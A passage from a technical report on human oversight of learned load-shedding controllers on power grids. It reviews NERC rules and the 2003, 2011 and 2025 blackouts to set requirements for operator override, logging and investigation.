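These documents mostly concern software that advises people, and the white paper's position is sound for that purpose. But if the position means that a person must approve every action, it rules out both learned load shedding for voltage emergencies and the under-frequency relays that have protected the grid for decades. NERC cannot have intended that. Its definition of an emergency, reproduced in NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (2010), covers conditions that require "automatic or immediate manual action".

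A more workable reading is that the operator has the final input on whether the controller is armed and how much it may do. Operators already have roughly this role with conventional remedial action schemes. They can know what a conventional scheme will do before they arm it, but arming a neural policy authorises actions that nobody has listed. On this reading, the final input means little unless the operator can see the policy's likely actions in advance.

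Under a footnote to NERC's certification rule, PER-003-2, an uncertified person may do an operator's work under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for it. This is a reasonably good analogy for supervising the slower controllers in the table. It fails for a controller that decides ten times a second, because nobody can watch and intervene the way a supervisor can when a trainee reaches for the wrong switch.

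### How operators work with AI advice

Operator approval protects the grid only if operators reject bad recommendations at a higher rate than good ones. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. An operator who reviews them all, catches half of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 4 percent of the right ones will block 25 wrong recommendations and 38 right ones.

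- Without the review, 50 decisions are wrong.
- With it, 25 wrong recommendations get through and the operator rejects 38 good ones, so 63 decisions are wrong.

The review may still be worthwhile, because cutting off a town for no reason can do more harm than rejecting a useful action. In this example, the review reduces total harm if a wrong action is on average more than about 1.5 times as harmful as a missed good one (38 ÷ 25). To know whether the review helps, a utility would need to measure how often operators catch wrong recommendations and how often they reject good ones. Automation bias would lower the first rate.

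Published work on control rooms does not yet supply those rates. Koster et al. based their design on two sessions in TenneT's control room, in which senior and regional operators thought aloud while making decisions. The sessions showed that forecasts become more certain as an event approaches, but the time to act runs out, so operators need different help at different times. A day ahead, the software should help them compare weather forecasts and test each plan against the others. Within the day, it should help them build a set of plans they can carry out in stages. In real time, they need one plan quickly.

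TenneT uses an AI-based tool called GridOptions, which recommends actions to prevent congestion up to 24 hours ahead. It presents evidence for and against several options instead of giving a single answer, which Koster and colleagues expect to reduce both excessive trust and excessive doubt. The design is sensible, but their 2026 study did not measure whether operators made better decisions with it. They also point out that operators still cannot tell the tool why they dislike an option and ask it to try again.

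*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues at PNNL, 2022) sets out a way to measure experts' trust and workload when a machine-learning assistant helps them with contingency analysis on a simulated grid. Both are worth measuring, but an operator can trust a tool, find the work easier and still approve a bad recommendation. Experiments with experts also take much of their time, and one trial of such an assistant had a single participant, who worked through scenarios with and without it.

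A more useful experiment would have operators work through realistic emergencies on a training simulator, with errors planted in a known share of the recommendations. These errors would resemble ones a trained policy might make. The researchers would record how many errors the operators caught, how many good recommendations they rejected, and how both changed with more alarms and less time. If the policy were wrong only 5 percent of the time, a session of 20 scenarios would contain one error on average, so the researchers would have to plant more errors than would occur naturally and account for how this may make operators more suspicious.

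### What an override requirement should specify

If a rule requires only "human override", an owner could comply by installing an off switch that nobody has practised using. A useful requirement for a fast load-shedding controller would cover at least four matters.

The certified operator on shift should be able to disarm the controller alone, from the control room, without asking its owner. The reliability coordinator can already order it disarmed under IRO-001-4, and an explicit rule would remove any doubt. Rearming it should be harder. If an operator disarmed the controller because it behaved strangely, the owner should have to explain the behaviour before anyone rearms it.

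Once the operator presses the switch, the controller should make no further cuts, but the customers it has already disconnected should stay disconnected until operators restore them, because reconnecting them all at once could cause a second emergency. Conventional under-voltage relays should remain in service behind the controller, with settings that let them complete the load shedding if the controller stops partway. For example, if the controller needs three cuts of 100 MW to restore voltage and the operator stops it after two, with voltage stuck at 0.92 p.u., relays set like those in the PNNL experiments would not respond.

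Operators need a display that shows whether the controller is armed, which approved version is running, whether its measurements are valid and how much load it could cut at that moment. Reliability coordinators also need to see the controller's status. An older version of their monitoring standard, included in a NERC petition, required them to monitor remedial action schemes in their own and neighbouring areas.

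The display could also show what the policy would do next. NERC (2016) proposed adding the "functions, and limits" of protection systems and remedial action schemes to the definition of the assessment that operators need every 30 minutes. Software could include a learned controller in that assessment by simulating the loss of each line with the policy running. On the 186-line grid from the earlier example, at a minute per simulation, a hundred processor cores would finish in about two minutes. The operator would then see a short list of the outages that would lead the policy to cut load, with the location and amount of each cut, and could disarm the policy or lower its cap if an entry looked wrong.

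This would restore part of what approval offers, because the operator would examine the decision before the emergency. But simulating all 17,205 double outages would take the same hundred cores almost three hours, and finishing in 30 minutes would take about 570 cores. A real fault may also differ from the simulated one in ways that change the policy's response.

PER-005-2 requires each control room to list its real-time tasks and verify that its operators can perform them. When a task is new or changes, the control room has six months to do this (R3.1), so a controller could be in service for half a year before every operator had shown that they could disarm it. Operators should be checked before a learned controller is first armed, and again after any retraining that changes what they should expect from it.

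R4 requires simulator training only for organisations that control equipment subject to interconnection reliability operating limits, or that have protection systems or operating guides to deal with violations of those limits. Such violations could cause instability or cascading outages. A utility outside that group could install a learned controller and never rehearse its failure on a simulator. Plant staff also need training if the controller can shut down generators. NERC's *PER-006-1* already requires them to learn how remedial action schemes affect their plant.

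Manual load shedding is a good model for such drills. Utilities practise it regularly, according to MRO, so that staff respond quickly when the order comes. Practice matters because operators may not act even when they have the authority, as when some did not shed load in the 2003 blackout. FERC notes that the task force on that blackout urged training in how to recognise and respond to "abnormal automation system activity".

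For a learned controller, the drills should therefore include cases in which the policy cuts load for no reason, does nothing during a collapse or acts on a frozen measurement. Each case needs a time target for disarming the controller. Even with a target of one minute, a PNNL-type controller could make 600 more decisions, so the automatic cap on the total load it can cut has to contain the damage until then. Some drills should also run with the controller switched off from the start, because operators who have relied on it for several summers will have had little practice managing a voltage emergency without it.

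## What the inquiry into the 2003 blackout would ask of a learned controller

On August 14, 2003, operators in northern Ohio had the authority to shed load, and for about an hour doing so could have kept a local problem from spreading, but they shed none. The blackout that followed hit an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand across eight US states and Ontario. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of US costs range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

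The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the day almost second by second. Nobody was using a learned controller, but the record is detailed enough to work out what data such a controller would have received and what investigators would have needed from it afterwards.

### From a lost generator to a cascade

The utility FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. MISO was its reliability coordinator, and PJM filled that role for the neighbouring utility, American Electric Power (AEP).

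| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's estimate of the state of the grid becomes unusable |
| 13:31 | Eastlake 5, a 597 MW generator near Cleveland, shuts down |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software fails |
| 15:05 | The Harding-Chamberlin line touches a tree and disconnects at 44 percent of its rating |
| 15:32 | The Hanna-Juniper line does the same at 88 percent |
| 15:41 | The Star-South Canton line does the same at 93 percent of its emergency rating |
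| From 15:39 | Smaller lines around Akron and Cleveland overload, sag and disconnect |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis-Star line disconnects, and the cascade begins |
| 16:10:36 to 16:13 | The cascade spreads through Michigan, Ontario, New York and beyond |

Without Eastlake 5, FirstEnergy had to import more power. In the investigators' simulations, after the first line was lost at 15:05, the grid could no longer withstand certain further failures without exceeding emergency limits. It could have withstood them with Eastlake 5 running.

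MISO should have noticed this. Its state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a model of the network, normally ran every five minutes and supplied the data for contingency analysis. At 12:15 it failed because the model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst corrected the model but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on and went to lunch. When colleagues restarted the program, it failed again because another line, Stuart-Atlanta, had disconnected at 14:02. An engineer worked out the cause, but a MISO operator mistakenly told him that the line was in service. The program did not return to full automatic operation until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

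At FirstEnergy, the alarm software stalled while processing a single event, and new data piled up behind it. The main server failed at 14:41 and its backup at 14:54. Support staff restarted the main server by 15:08 but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again. Operators did not tell them about the problem until 15:42. NERC pointed out in its own July 2004 report on the blackout that scores of routine alarms would normally have arrived in that time. Throughout, FirstEnergy's computers kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to MISO and AEP.

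Unlike the three lines that hit trees, Sammis-Star disconnected without a short circuit. One of its relays had a backup setting, called zone 3, for clearing faults well beyond the end of the line. Current was so high and voltage so low that the relay responded as if to a distant fault. Thirteen other important lines disconnected on similar settings in the next five minutes. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units had shut down.

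The task force sorted the causes of the blackout into four groups:

- FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council did not understand how weak the grid around Cleveland and Akron was, and FirstEnergy used unsuitable voltage limits.
- FirstEnergy's operators did not recognise that the grid's condition was getting worse.
- FirstEnergy let trees grow too close to its lines.
- The reliability coordinators did not give FirstEnergy effective help in diagnosing the problem.

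NERC counted only the last three as causes. It considered the low voltages a serious deficiency but did not think a voltage collapse started the blackout. The task force agreed, because voltage around Cleveland settled at a low but stable level after each loss. The 2003 blackout is therefore an awkward test for a PNNL-type controller, which is meant to restore voltage after a fault. In Ohio, the more urgent problem was that too few lines were carrying too much power.

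### The load that nobody shed

The investigators simulated two load cuts in the Cleveland-Akron area and measured the effect at Star, a substation south of Cleveland.

| Load cut | Deadline | Voltage at Star | Loading of the critical line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | 15:41 | Rises from 0.917 to 0.956 p.u. | Star-South Canton falls from 91 to 87 percent of its emergency rating |
| 1,500 MW | 16:05:57 | Rises from 0.908 to 0.959 p.u. | Sammis-Star falls from 120 to 101 percent of its emergency rating |

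The smaller cut might not have saved Star-South Canton, which had already touched the tree twice, but it would have kept Sammis-Star in service later. After a 24-minute wait, the necessary cut was three times as large. The task force concluded that this larger cut would have averted the blackout. It would have disconnected about 12 percent of FirstEnergy's load to protect an area with 41 times as much demand as the load cut.

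Nobody shed load mainly because FirstEnergy's operators did not know they had lost the lines. AEP called them twice about the Star-South Canton line before it finally failed, and a nuclear plant operator called three times about voltage swings. But the operators' alarm screen showed no new alarms, so they assumed the trouble was on someone else's grid. Around 15:45 a shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, but FirstEnergy never declared an emergency.

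Even if FirstEnergy's operators had known, they were badly prepared to act. The company had no automatic under-voltage load shedding, and its manual load-shedding plan was for generation shortages. Operators could open few of its load breakers remotely, so staff would often have had to drive to substations. The operators also had no simulator training for emergencies.

AEP and PJM did see the overload on Star-South Canton. At 15:35 they began arranging to cancel 350 MW of scheduled power transfers, a procedure that usually takes 30 to 60 minutes. The line failed six minutes later. The investigators calculated that the cancellation would have barely reduced the line's load anyway, because most of the power was going to local customers.

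### What a learned controller would have received

No learned controller was on the grid that day, so what follows about one is inference. The most important question is where the controller's data would have come from.

| Source of data | 15:05 to 15:41 | 15:41 to 16:05:57 |
|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy's alarms | Nothing | Nothing |
| FirstEnergy's measurements, with the controller running on the servers that failed | Nothing until 15:08, then valid | Nothing from 15:46 to 15:59, otherwise valid |
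| MISO's state estimator | Almost nothing usable | Usable, but automatic only from 16:04 |
| Sensors wired directly to the controller | Valid | Valid |

A controller that relied on alarms or on MISO's estimate would have lacked accurate information about the grid for most of the hour, as the operators did. A controller running on FirstEnergy's servers would have had good measurements at first. But support staff restarted both servers at 15:46 to fix the alarms, which would have put the controller out of action for 13 of the last 24 minutes in which shedding load could still have averted the cascade. A controller that read sensors directly and ran on a separate computer would have avoided both problems.

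Before 15:05 the grid could still withstand any single failure, so an emergency controller should have done nothing. The first two lines then failed at 44 and 88 percent of their ratings. Even with good data, an *RL2Grid* controller that does nothing while every line is below 95 percent of its rating would have stayed idle through both failures, and its measurements would not have revealed the trees that caused them.

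After 15:32, the Star-South Canton line carried about 120 percent of its normal rating, still below its emergency rating. An *RL2Grid* controller could now have recognised the overload, but it cannot shed load. The investigators found that changing generation alone would not have solved the later overloads, and that only heavy load shedding could have relieved Star-South Canton.

A PNNL-type controller can shed load, and the best time to do so was after 15:41, when voltage at Star was well below the 0.95 p.u. the controller is trained to restore. Whether it would have acted depends on details of its training. Suppose Star is the only bus below the limit, at 0.908 p.u., and one unit of load is 100 MW.

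- The shortfall is 0.042 p.u. and costs 10.9 points per step (0.042 × 260).
- Cutting 1,500 MW costs 2,250 points (15 × 150).
- The cut would pay for itself after about 206 steps, or 21 seconds.

That is longer than the few seconds these controllers are trained to handle, so a policy based only on these two terms might have left the voltage low. The fixed penalty of 1,000 points per step would have justified the cut within three steps, but it begins four seconds after a fault. This emergency had built up over an hour, through several faults and overloads, and it is unclear when the four seconds should have begun. The controller had also never been trained on a grid with three major lines missing. Finding out what it would have done would require running it on the recorded data.

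The controller's cap on load cuts might also have been too low. In the earlier example of three buses with 500 MW of load each, the planner's studies limited the total cut to 500 MW. A cap of that size around Cleveland would have been enough at 15:41 but only a third of the cut needed at 16:05. Some breakers also had no remote control, so no controller could have opened them.

The blackout is better evidence for installing ordinary under-voltage relays than for installing a learned controller. According to the task force, such relay schemes typically act when voltage falls to between 0.89 and 0.92 p.u., after a delay of several seconds. Relays set to 0.92 would have acted on the voltage at Star, though relays set to 0.90 would not have. There were minutes in which to act and the local measurements were valid, so the response hardly needed to be fast or subtle.

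If the controller had only given advice, the operators might well have ignored it. They had already discounted correct reports from AEP because their own screens showed nothing wrong. A recommendation at 15:35 to disconnect 500 MW of load would have looked like a malfunction, and an operator who could disarm the controller might have done so.

### After Sammis-Star

The task force was somewhat inconsistent about whether shedding load could still have helped after Sammis-Star disconnected at 16:05:57. It concluded that the opportunity had passed, but it also reported simulations suggesting that under-voltage relays in northeast Ohio might have acted by 16:09:06, in time to reduce or eliminate later overloads. If so, a fast automatic scheme had three more minutes to act. A PNNL-type controller would have made almost 1,900 decisions in that time, but operators would have had very little time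 to understand what was happening.

From 16:10:36, power surged back and forth across the region and the grid broke into separate islands. Under-frequency relays cut more than 10,600 MW of load in New York and 7,800 MW in Ontario, yet large parts of both lost power. One reason is that many generators had protection settings that were not coordinated with the load-shedding programme, so they disconnected while the relays were still cutting load to balance supply and demand.

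A PNNL-type controller would have been poorly suited to this situation because it doesn't measure frequency. South and west of the break, the surviving grid suddenly had about 3,700 MW too much generation, and its frequency was 60.3 Hz. If the controller had cut load there in response to a brief voltage dip, it would have increased the surplus. The task force also tested schemes that deliberately split the grid to stop a cascade, and found that they would have been ineffective that day.

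### Missing, frozen and wrong data

The bad data on August 14 took several forms, and a learned controller would need a different check for each.

Missing data is the easiest data problem to detect. The controller should check that a message arrives from every sensor at a set interval and warn the operators when one doesn't. FirstEnergy's alarm system had no such check, so when messages stopped, operators saw the same thing they would have seen if nothing were wrong.

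Frozen data is harder to detect because the numbers look reasonable. When FirstEnergy's servers failed, the paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, but their pens stayed at the last valid measurement. A PNNL-type controller with the same fault would receive ten identical voltage readings, which would look like a perfectly stable grid. Real voltage always varies slightly, so a check for readings that never change would catch this. Each reading should also carry the time the sensor took it, not just the time it arrived.

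Data can be current and complete but still wrong. FirstEnergy rated Sammis-Star at 1,310 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a measure that includes reactive power), while MISO, PJM and AEP used an emergency rating of 1,076 MVA. If the line carried 1,200 MVA, a controller using FirstEnergy's rating would calculate the load as 92 percent of the limit and would not detect an emergency, while one using the lower rating would calculate 112 percent. Training cannot correct a wrong rating in a controller's settings.

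The same applies to the limits in a reward. NERC found that FirstEnergy had lowered its minimum voltages for the Cleveland-Akron area in 1999, and that nobody had challenged the change. If FirstEnergy had trained a controller with a minimum of 0.90 p.u., the controller would have learned that 0.908 p.u. was acceptable. An outside reviewer would have needed to question the limit itself, however well the controller met it.

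When the model in MISO's state estimator did not match the measurements, the estimator failed to produce a valid solution, and an engineer could investigate. An ordinary neural network lacks this safeguard and turns any 110 numbers into an action, even if they describe an impossible grid. A developer would have to add a separate program that compares the readings with each other and with the grid model, and blocks the policy when they disagree too much. Conventional relays would then have to take over, because such disagreements are most likely when lines are failing and the grid needs protection.

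### How investigators rebuilt the sequence

The investigators collected more than 10,000 files, including phone recordings, control-room logs and data from fault recorders at substations. They had to use these files to put more than 800 events in order, most of which happened within about six minutes. Many devices had recorded the time, but their clocks were not all set to the same time. NERC wrote that the lack of synchronised recorders made the reconstruction "very difficult".

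The investigators checked one kind of evidence against another. For the Harding-Chamberlin line, relay data showed the typical pattern of a tree contact and indicated where it had happened. A field team went there and found the remains of a tree with burn marks. For Hanna-Juniper, a tree-trimming crew working nearby had seen the contact.

Simulation helped the investigators separate causes from coincidences. Engineers built a model of the grid at 15:00, adjusted it to match the recorded measurements, and then removed each line and generator in turn. They also tested what would have happened if operators had shed load or restored a line. The investigators ruled out a proposed cause if the next event could have happened without it. This test showed that losing the Stuart-Atlanta line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid and mattered only because it disrupted MISO's estimate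 of the grid's state.

The simulations also showed that the models planners and operators in the region used before the blackout often underestimated how much reactive power customers drew.

Many generator owners gave the investigators little information about why their units had shut down. Even when an owner reported a time, the investigators often could not tell whether it was when the generator's protection detected a problem or when the unit stopped supplying power several seconds later.

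The people involved were also imperfect witnesses. A FirstEnergy operator's log has an entry for 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but the investigators could not determine whether the operator wrote it then or added it later.

### What investigators would need from the controller

A learned controller could be a much better source of evidence than an operator's memory, provided that its owner kept the right records. For each decision, investigators would need:

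- the exact version of the weights, the surrounding software and the settings, including any cap on load;
- every input as the controller received it, with its quality checks and the time of measurement;
- the network model and line ratings in use, if the policy relied on them;
- the policy's output, the command actually sent after any cap, and confirmation that the breaker opened;
- each time an operator armed, disarmed or limited the controller.

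These records would not take much space. The 2019 PNNL controller receives 11 new numbers every tenth of a second and controls three buses. If each number and each bus's command takes four bytes and each time stamp takes eight, the record of one decision takes 64 bytes. The records would total about 55 megabytes a day, or 20 gigabytes a year, roughly as much data as the whole 2003 investigation collected. Additional time stamps and quality checks would increase the total, but a utility could easily keep several years of records.

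The log should be on separate equipment. FirstEnergy's alarm and logging software failed together, which left a gap in the record for the period the investigators most needed to see.

Clocks need to be much more accurate than they were in 2003. Suppose a line disconnects at 16:05:57.0 and the policy responds by cutting load at 16:05:57.3. If the controller's clock is half a second slow, the log will record the cut at 16:05:56.8, before the line disconnected. Investigators might then conclude that the policy acted for no reason, or that the cut caused the line to disconnect.

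Engineers could replay the decision from complete records by feeding the same inputs to the same version of the policy. They would also need the previous ten readings, any random numbers the program used, and hardware or software that reproduces its arithmetic closely enough. If the replay produced a different command, either the record was incomplete or the controller malfunctioned.

Engineers could then change one input at a time. If the policy cut 300 MW after a sensor froze at 0.80 p.u., they could replace that reading with the true value of 0.97 and run the policy again. If it no longer made the cut, the frozen sensor was a necessary part of the cause. The 2003 investigators applied the same test to the grid, but it can't be applied to a human operator, for example by removing one phone call and rerunning the afternoon. With a learned controller, it would take seconds.

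Once engineers change an action in a replay, the later measurements in the log no longer apply, because the grid would have responded differently. To find out whether a different cut would have prevented a blackout, they need a simulator, whose errors can affect the answer.

If a controller had disconnected 1,500 MW of load at 16:00 and prevented the cascade, the public would have seen a large power cut on a calm summer day and no sign of the blackout it averted. The owner would have had to prove that the cut was necessary, with much the same simulations the task force used.

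Replay also shows only which inputs led to an action, not why training produced a policy that responds to them that way. To explain that, investigators would need the training scenarios, the simulator, the reward and its weights, earlier versions of the policy, and the tests its developers ran. They would also need the written statement of expected behaviour that the review of any real operation requires.

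NERC traced the alarm processor's failure in the 2003 blackout to decisions by people and organisations, such as not installing a monitor for the alarms, and refused to accept the failure itself as a cause. By the same standard, "the neural network made an error" would not be an acceptable finding. Investigators would have to ask who chose the reward, who left a certain outage out of the training, and who approved the policy despite that omission.

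Owners and suppliers would need to agree in advance to give investigators this access. In 2003, some grid operators described data about generators as commercially sensitive. The task force could not compel evidence in Canada, although the US Department of Energy could demand it in the United States. A supplier might similarly treat weights and training data as trade secrets, so a utility should not arm a controller unless its contract with the supplier lets investigators examine both.

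### What became of the recommendations

The task force made 46 recommendations. Several of the most important are now ordinary grid practice and would directly affect a learned controller.

| Recommendation | What happened | What it would mean for a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Make reliability standards mandatory | Congress passed the law in 2005, and the first standards became enforceable in 2007 | Rules on logging and data checks should be in a standard, with penalties |
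| Improve training for emergencies | NERC standards now cover certification and training | Operators and support staff should practise controller failures together |
| Give operators better tools | NERC requires regular assessments of the grid and a monitor that reports a failed alarm processor | The controller needs a monitor that keeps working when the controller fails |
| Validate models against real events | NERC requires planners to do this regularly | Developers should test the training simulator in the same way |
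| Install synchronised data recorders | NERC requires them at selected substations and power plants, accurate to two milliseconds | The controller's log should meet the same standard |
| Review zone 3 relay settings | NERC now sets minimum loads that relays on important lines must tolerate | Developers should test overloads that involve no fault |
| Study under-voltage load shedding | NERC told each region to do so, but such programmes are still not compulsory everywhere | Developers should compare the policy with well-tuned relays |

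The relay rule is a useful precedent because the relays that spread the 2003 cascade, including the one on Sammis-Star, acted exactly as their engineers had set them. The task force estimated that if the lines they disconnected had stayed in service, the grid might have held together for another 15 minutes to an hour, perhaps long enough for someone to act. NERC's rule now normally requires such relays to tolerate at least 150 percent of a line's rating, compared with the roughly 120 percent at which Sammis-Star disconnected. The owner of a learned controller would likewise need to show that its design is safe for the grid, as well as that it works as designed.

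Those relays also show the danger of repeating one design across a region. The task force called them the common mode of failure that accelerated the spread of the cascade. If many relays run the same trained network, planners should therefore study a wrong action by all of them as one failure rather than as many separate, unlikely ones.

NERC also required that, by June 30, 2004, FirstEnergy be able to reduce load in the Cleveland-Akron area by 1,500 MW within ten minutes of an instruction, either by hand or automatically. Ten minutes would have been fast enough on August 14 if the operators had recognised the emergency by 15:55. The requirement is a reasonable model for a utility that wants to install a learned controller, because operators could still shed enough load if the controller did nothing.

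The task force recommended that independent experts test and certify control-room systems every year, and that support staff at FirstEnergy and MISO never change how monitoring tools work without the consent of operations staff. NERC's standards do not go as far, and rely more on utilities' own procedures than on annual outside certification. For a learned controller, the consent rule would be easier to adopt than annual certification. Developers could not load new weights until the operators on shift knew what had changed and agreed to it.

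## Later blackouts and events that no study had foreseen

Planners can study only the events they think of and the equipment their models include. In 2011, an automatic scheme that none of the affected companies had studied cut San Diego off from the western grid. In 2025, automatic load shedding in Spain and Portugal disconnected customers as designed. But the emergency had begun with voltage that was too high, and disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage further.

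### The separation of San Diego in 2011

On September 8, 2011, a 500 kV line in Arizona short-circuited and disconnected during maintenance work, according to *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout Causes and Recommendations* by the FERC engineer Mirheydar (2012). The line was part of the main route for power from Arizona to San Diego. The joint staff inquiry by FERC and NERC (2012) found that the grid should have survived losing the line, as it had when the same line disconnected that July. But within 11 minutes, about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and Mexico had lost power.

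Power for San Diego first shifted to lower-voltage equipment further north. Within 40 seconds, relays disconnected two overloaded transformers in the Coachella Valley. Their owner had set the relays to disconnect them at 127 percent of the normal rating, close to the emergency rating of 110 percent, so operators had no time to reduce the load. More transformers, lines and generators then disconnected, until five lines south from the San Onofre nuclear plant carried all the power flowing into the San Diego area.

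The utility Southern California Edison had an automatic scheme at San Onofre to separate its grid from San Diego's if the lines between them became too heavily loaded. At 15:38:21 the scheme disconnected the two grids, which left San Diego, Baja California and the Arizona city of Yuma as an electrical island with far more demand than generation.

Under-frequency relays began cutting load in less than a second. San Diego's relays shed 3,080 MW, Baja California's 512 MW and Yuma's 209 MW. Frequency paused at about 57.2 Hz, but protection systems had already disconnected some generators. Baja California lost about 590 MW of generation, more than the load its relays had shed, so it drew more power from San Diego. Frequency then fell below 57 Hz, where most of the remaining generators disconnected. The whole island lost power within 17 seconds of the separation.

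Baja California's utility told the inquiry that it had designed its load shedding for a different island, one covering the whole southern part of the western grid. The same problem arose in the Czech Republic in July 2025, when a small area separated with too little generation. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) reports that under-frequency load shedding could not prevent its immediate collapse. (ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's transmission system operators.)

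### Why nobody had studied the scheme

Southern California Edison classified the San Onofre scheme as a "safety net", meaning a last defence against rare events outside normal planning. Under the western region's guideline, a safety net needed outside review only if its unintended operation could cause a cascade or violate another performance standard. This rule was circular, because the owner could not know whether the scheme was dangerous without studying it. FERC and NERC found that no affected company, including the owner, had studied the scheme's effect on the wider grid. They recommended periodic studies of all such schemes together, covering what happens when they operate correctly, operate when they should not, or fail to operate.

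The blackout began with an ordinary N-1 contingency, but the studies misrepresented the grid around it. Many left out the lower-voltage transformers that failed first. The Arizona utility that owned the line relied on a yearly manual that did not account for the generators out for maintenance that day. Another utility often reused old results in what were supposed to be fresh daily studies.

A learned controller could conceivably have helped by cutting load in San Diego to relieve the five lines during the 11 minutes before the separation scheme acted. But its developers would probably have trained it on the same incomplete models. Without the scheme in the simulator, the controller would not have learned that a certain level of flow on those lines would cut off the city.

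### Why cutting load raises voltage

*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that a transmission line both produces and consumes reactive power. Its production depends on voltage, so it stays fairly steady, while its consumption depends on the square of the current. Suppose a line always produces 100 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) and consumes 160 Mvar at full load.

- At full load, the line draws a net 60 Mvar from the grid, which lowers voltage.
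- At half load, its consumption falls to a quarter, or 40 Mvar. The line now supplies a net 60 Mvar, which raises voltage.

Disconnecting customers raises voltage because it removes motors that consume reactive power and lightens the load on the lines that supply them. Load shedding therefore works in the low-voltage emergencies that developers train PNNL-type controllers to handle, but it makes the problem worse when voltage is already too high.

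Operators normally deal with high voltage by other means. They switch on shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, or they have generators absorb more. When demand is low, they also switch off some lines so that the others carry more current. *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* (Rouco, 2026) reports that about 27 percent of the 400 kV line length in central and southern Spain was switched off for this reason at 9:00 on the morning of the blackout.

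### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power, affecting more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E convened a panel of 49 experts, whose final report appeared on March 20, 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the blackout Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first of its kind.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power and voltage oscillate in two episodes, and operators act to damp them |
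| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, many small generators disconnect, and voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding starts |
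| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The grid collapses |

The operators' response to the oscillations contributed to the later emergency. They reconnected lines to strengthen the grid and reduced exports to France, which lightened the load on the lines. The oscillations had also pulled voltage down, so the operators switched off some shunt reactors. These steps stopped the oscillations but raised voltage. By 12:32 operators had switched some reactors back on, but only about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was in use, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The rest had to be switched on manually, which took too long.

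Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates that the 500 MW reduction in output removed about 100 Mvar of absorption. The Granada disconnection removed another 165 Mvar at once. Each loss raised the voltage and caused more plants to disconnect, which raised the voltage further.

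Voltage on Spain's 400 kV grid stayed below the legal limit of 435 kV until 12:33:18, but plants disconnected before then. Some did so because their owners had set the protection too low. Others may have had a higher voltage on their own side of the transformer than on the grid. Albustami and Taha point out that standard security checks do not cover this because they calculate voltage on the transmission grid rather than at the plants' relays.

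Rouco estimated how much generation the grid could lose before voltage at a substation near Seville rose out of control. He put this margin at 1,268 MW, less than the 1,635 MW lost in the three main disconnections he counted. Reversing the operators' line and reactor switching would have raised the margin to 2,964 MW. The electricity companies Endesa and Iberdrola commissioned the study, and both had an interest in the grid operator being blamed. But the estimate agrees with the panel's finding that the response to the oscillations raised voltage.

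### What load shedding did to frequency and voltage

As generators disconnected, frequency fell and the defence plans began cutting load. These are the amounts for Spain in Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the country's grid operator:

| Frequency | Load disconnected |
|---|---|
| 49.5 Hz | About 2,000 MW of pumps at hydroelectric plants |
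| 49.3 Hz | Another 588 MW of pumps |
| 49.0 Hz | 1,402 MW of large customers on the transmission grid, and customers on local networks |

The load cut in the table comes to almost 4,000 MW, even without the local networks. Frequency still fell to 48.46 Hz by the time the lines to France disconnected, and then below 47.8 Hz, because generators were disconnecting faster than load shedding could compensate. A direct-current link, which operators had set to constant power to damp the oscillations, also kept exporting 1,000 MW to France, offsetting about a quarter of the load cut.

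According to Red Eléctrica, disconnecting this load raised voltage and spread the problem from the south into the northern half of the country. The company had reasons to point to causes other than its own decisions, and Spain's competition authority later opened an investigation into it. Modern Power Systems reports that the Spanish government's inquiry concluded more cautiously that load shedding may have contributed to the overvoltage. Bialek, of Imperial College London, agrees that load shedding made the overvoltage worse but says blocking it would not have prevented the blackout.

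Load shedding probably slowed the fall in frequency a little by reducing the power shortage, but it also raised the voltage, and high voltage was why generators were disconnecting. By 12:33:19 the grid needed less load to stop the fall in frequency but more load to bring down the voltage, so no amount of load shedding could have solved both problems.

The panel found that the defence plans met their requirements, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Their designers had prepared mainly for shortages of generation. The panel's main recommendations therefore go well beyond load shedding:

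- Generators should adjust their reactive power to the voltage wherever possible.
- Shunt reactors should switch automatically.
- Spain should keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV, as other EU countries do.
- Grid operators should check that plants' protection settings match the grid's needs.
- Defence plans should detect and respond to fast changes in voltage.
- Load shedding should take account of solar panels on local networks.

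These recommendations are voluntary, and several would need only conventional automation. According to Bialek, about half of the shunt reactors in France can already connect automatically when voltage rises quickly.

### What a load-shedding policy would do

A PNNL-type controller has no useful action in an overvoltage emergency because it can only cut load. Its basic reward penalises every cut but not high voltage, so a perfectly trained policy would do nothing, which would at least avoid making the overvoltage worse.

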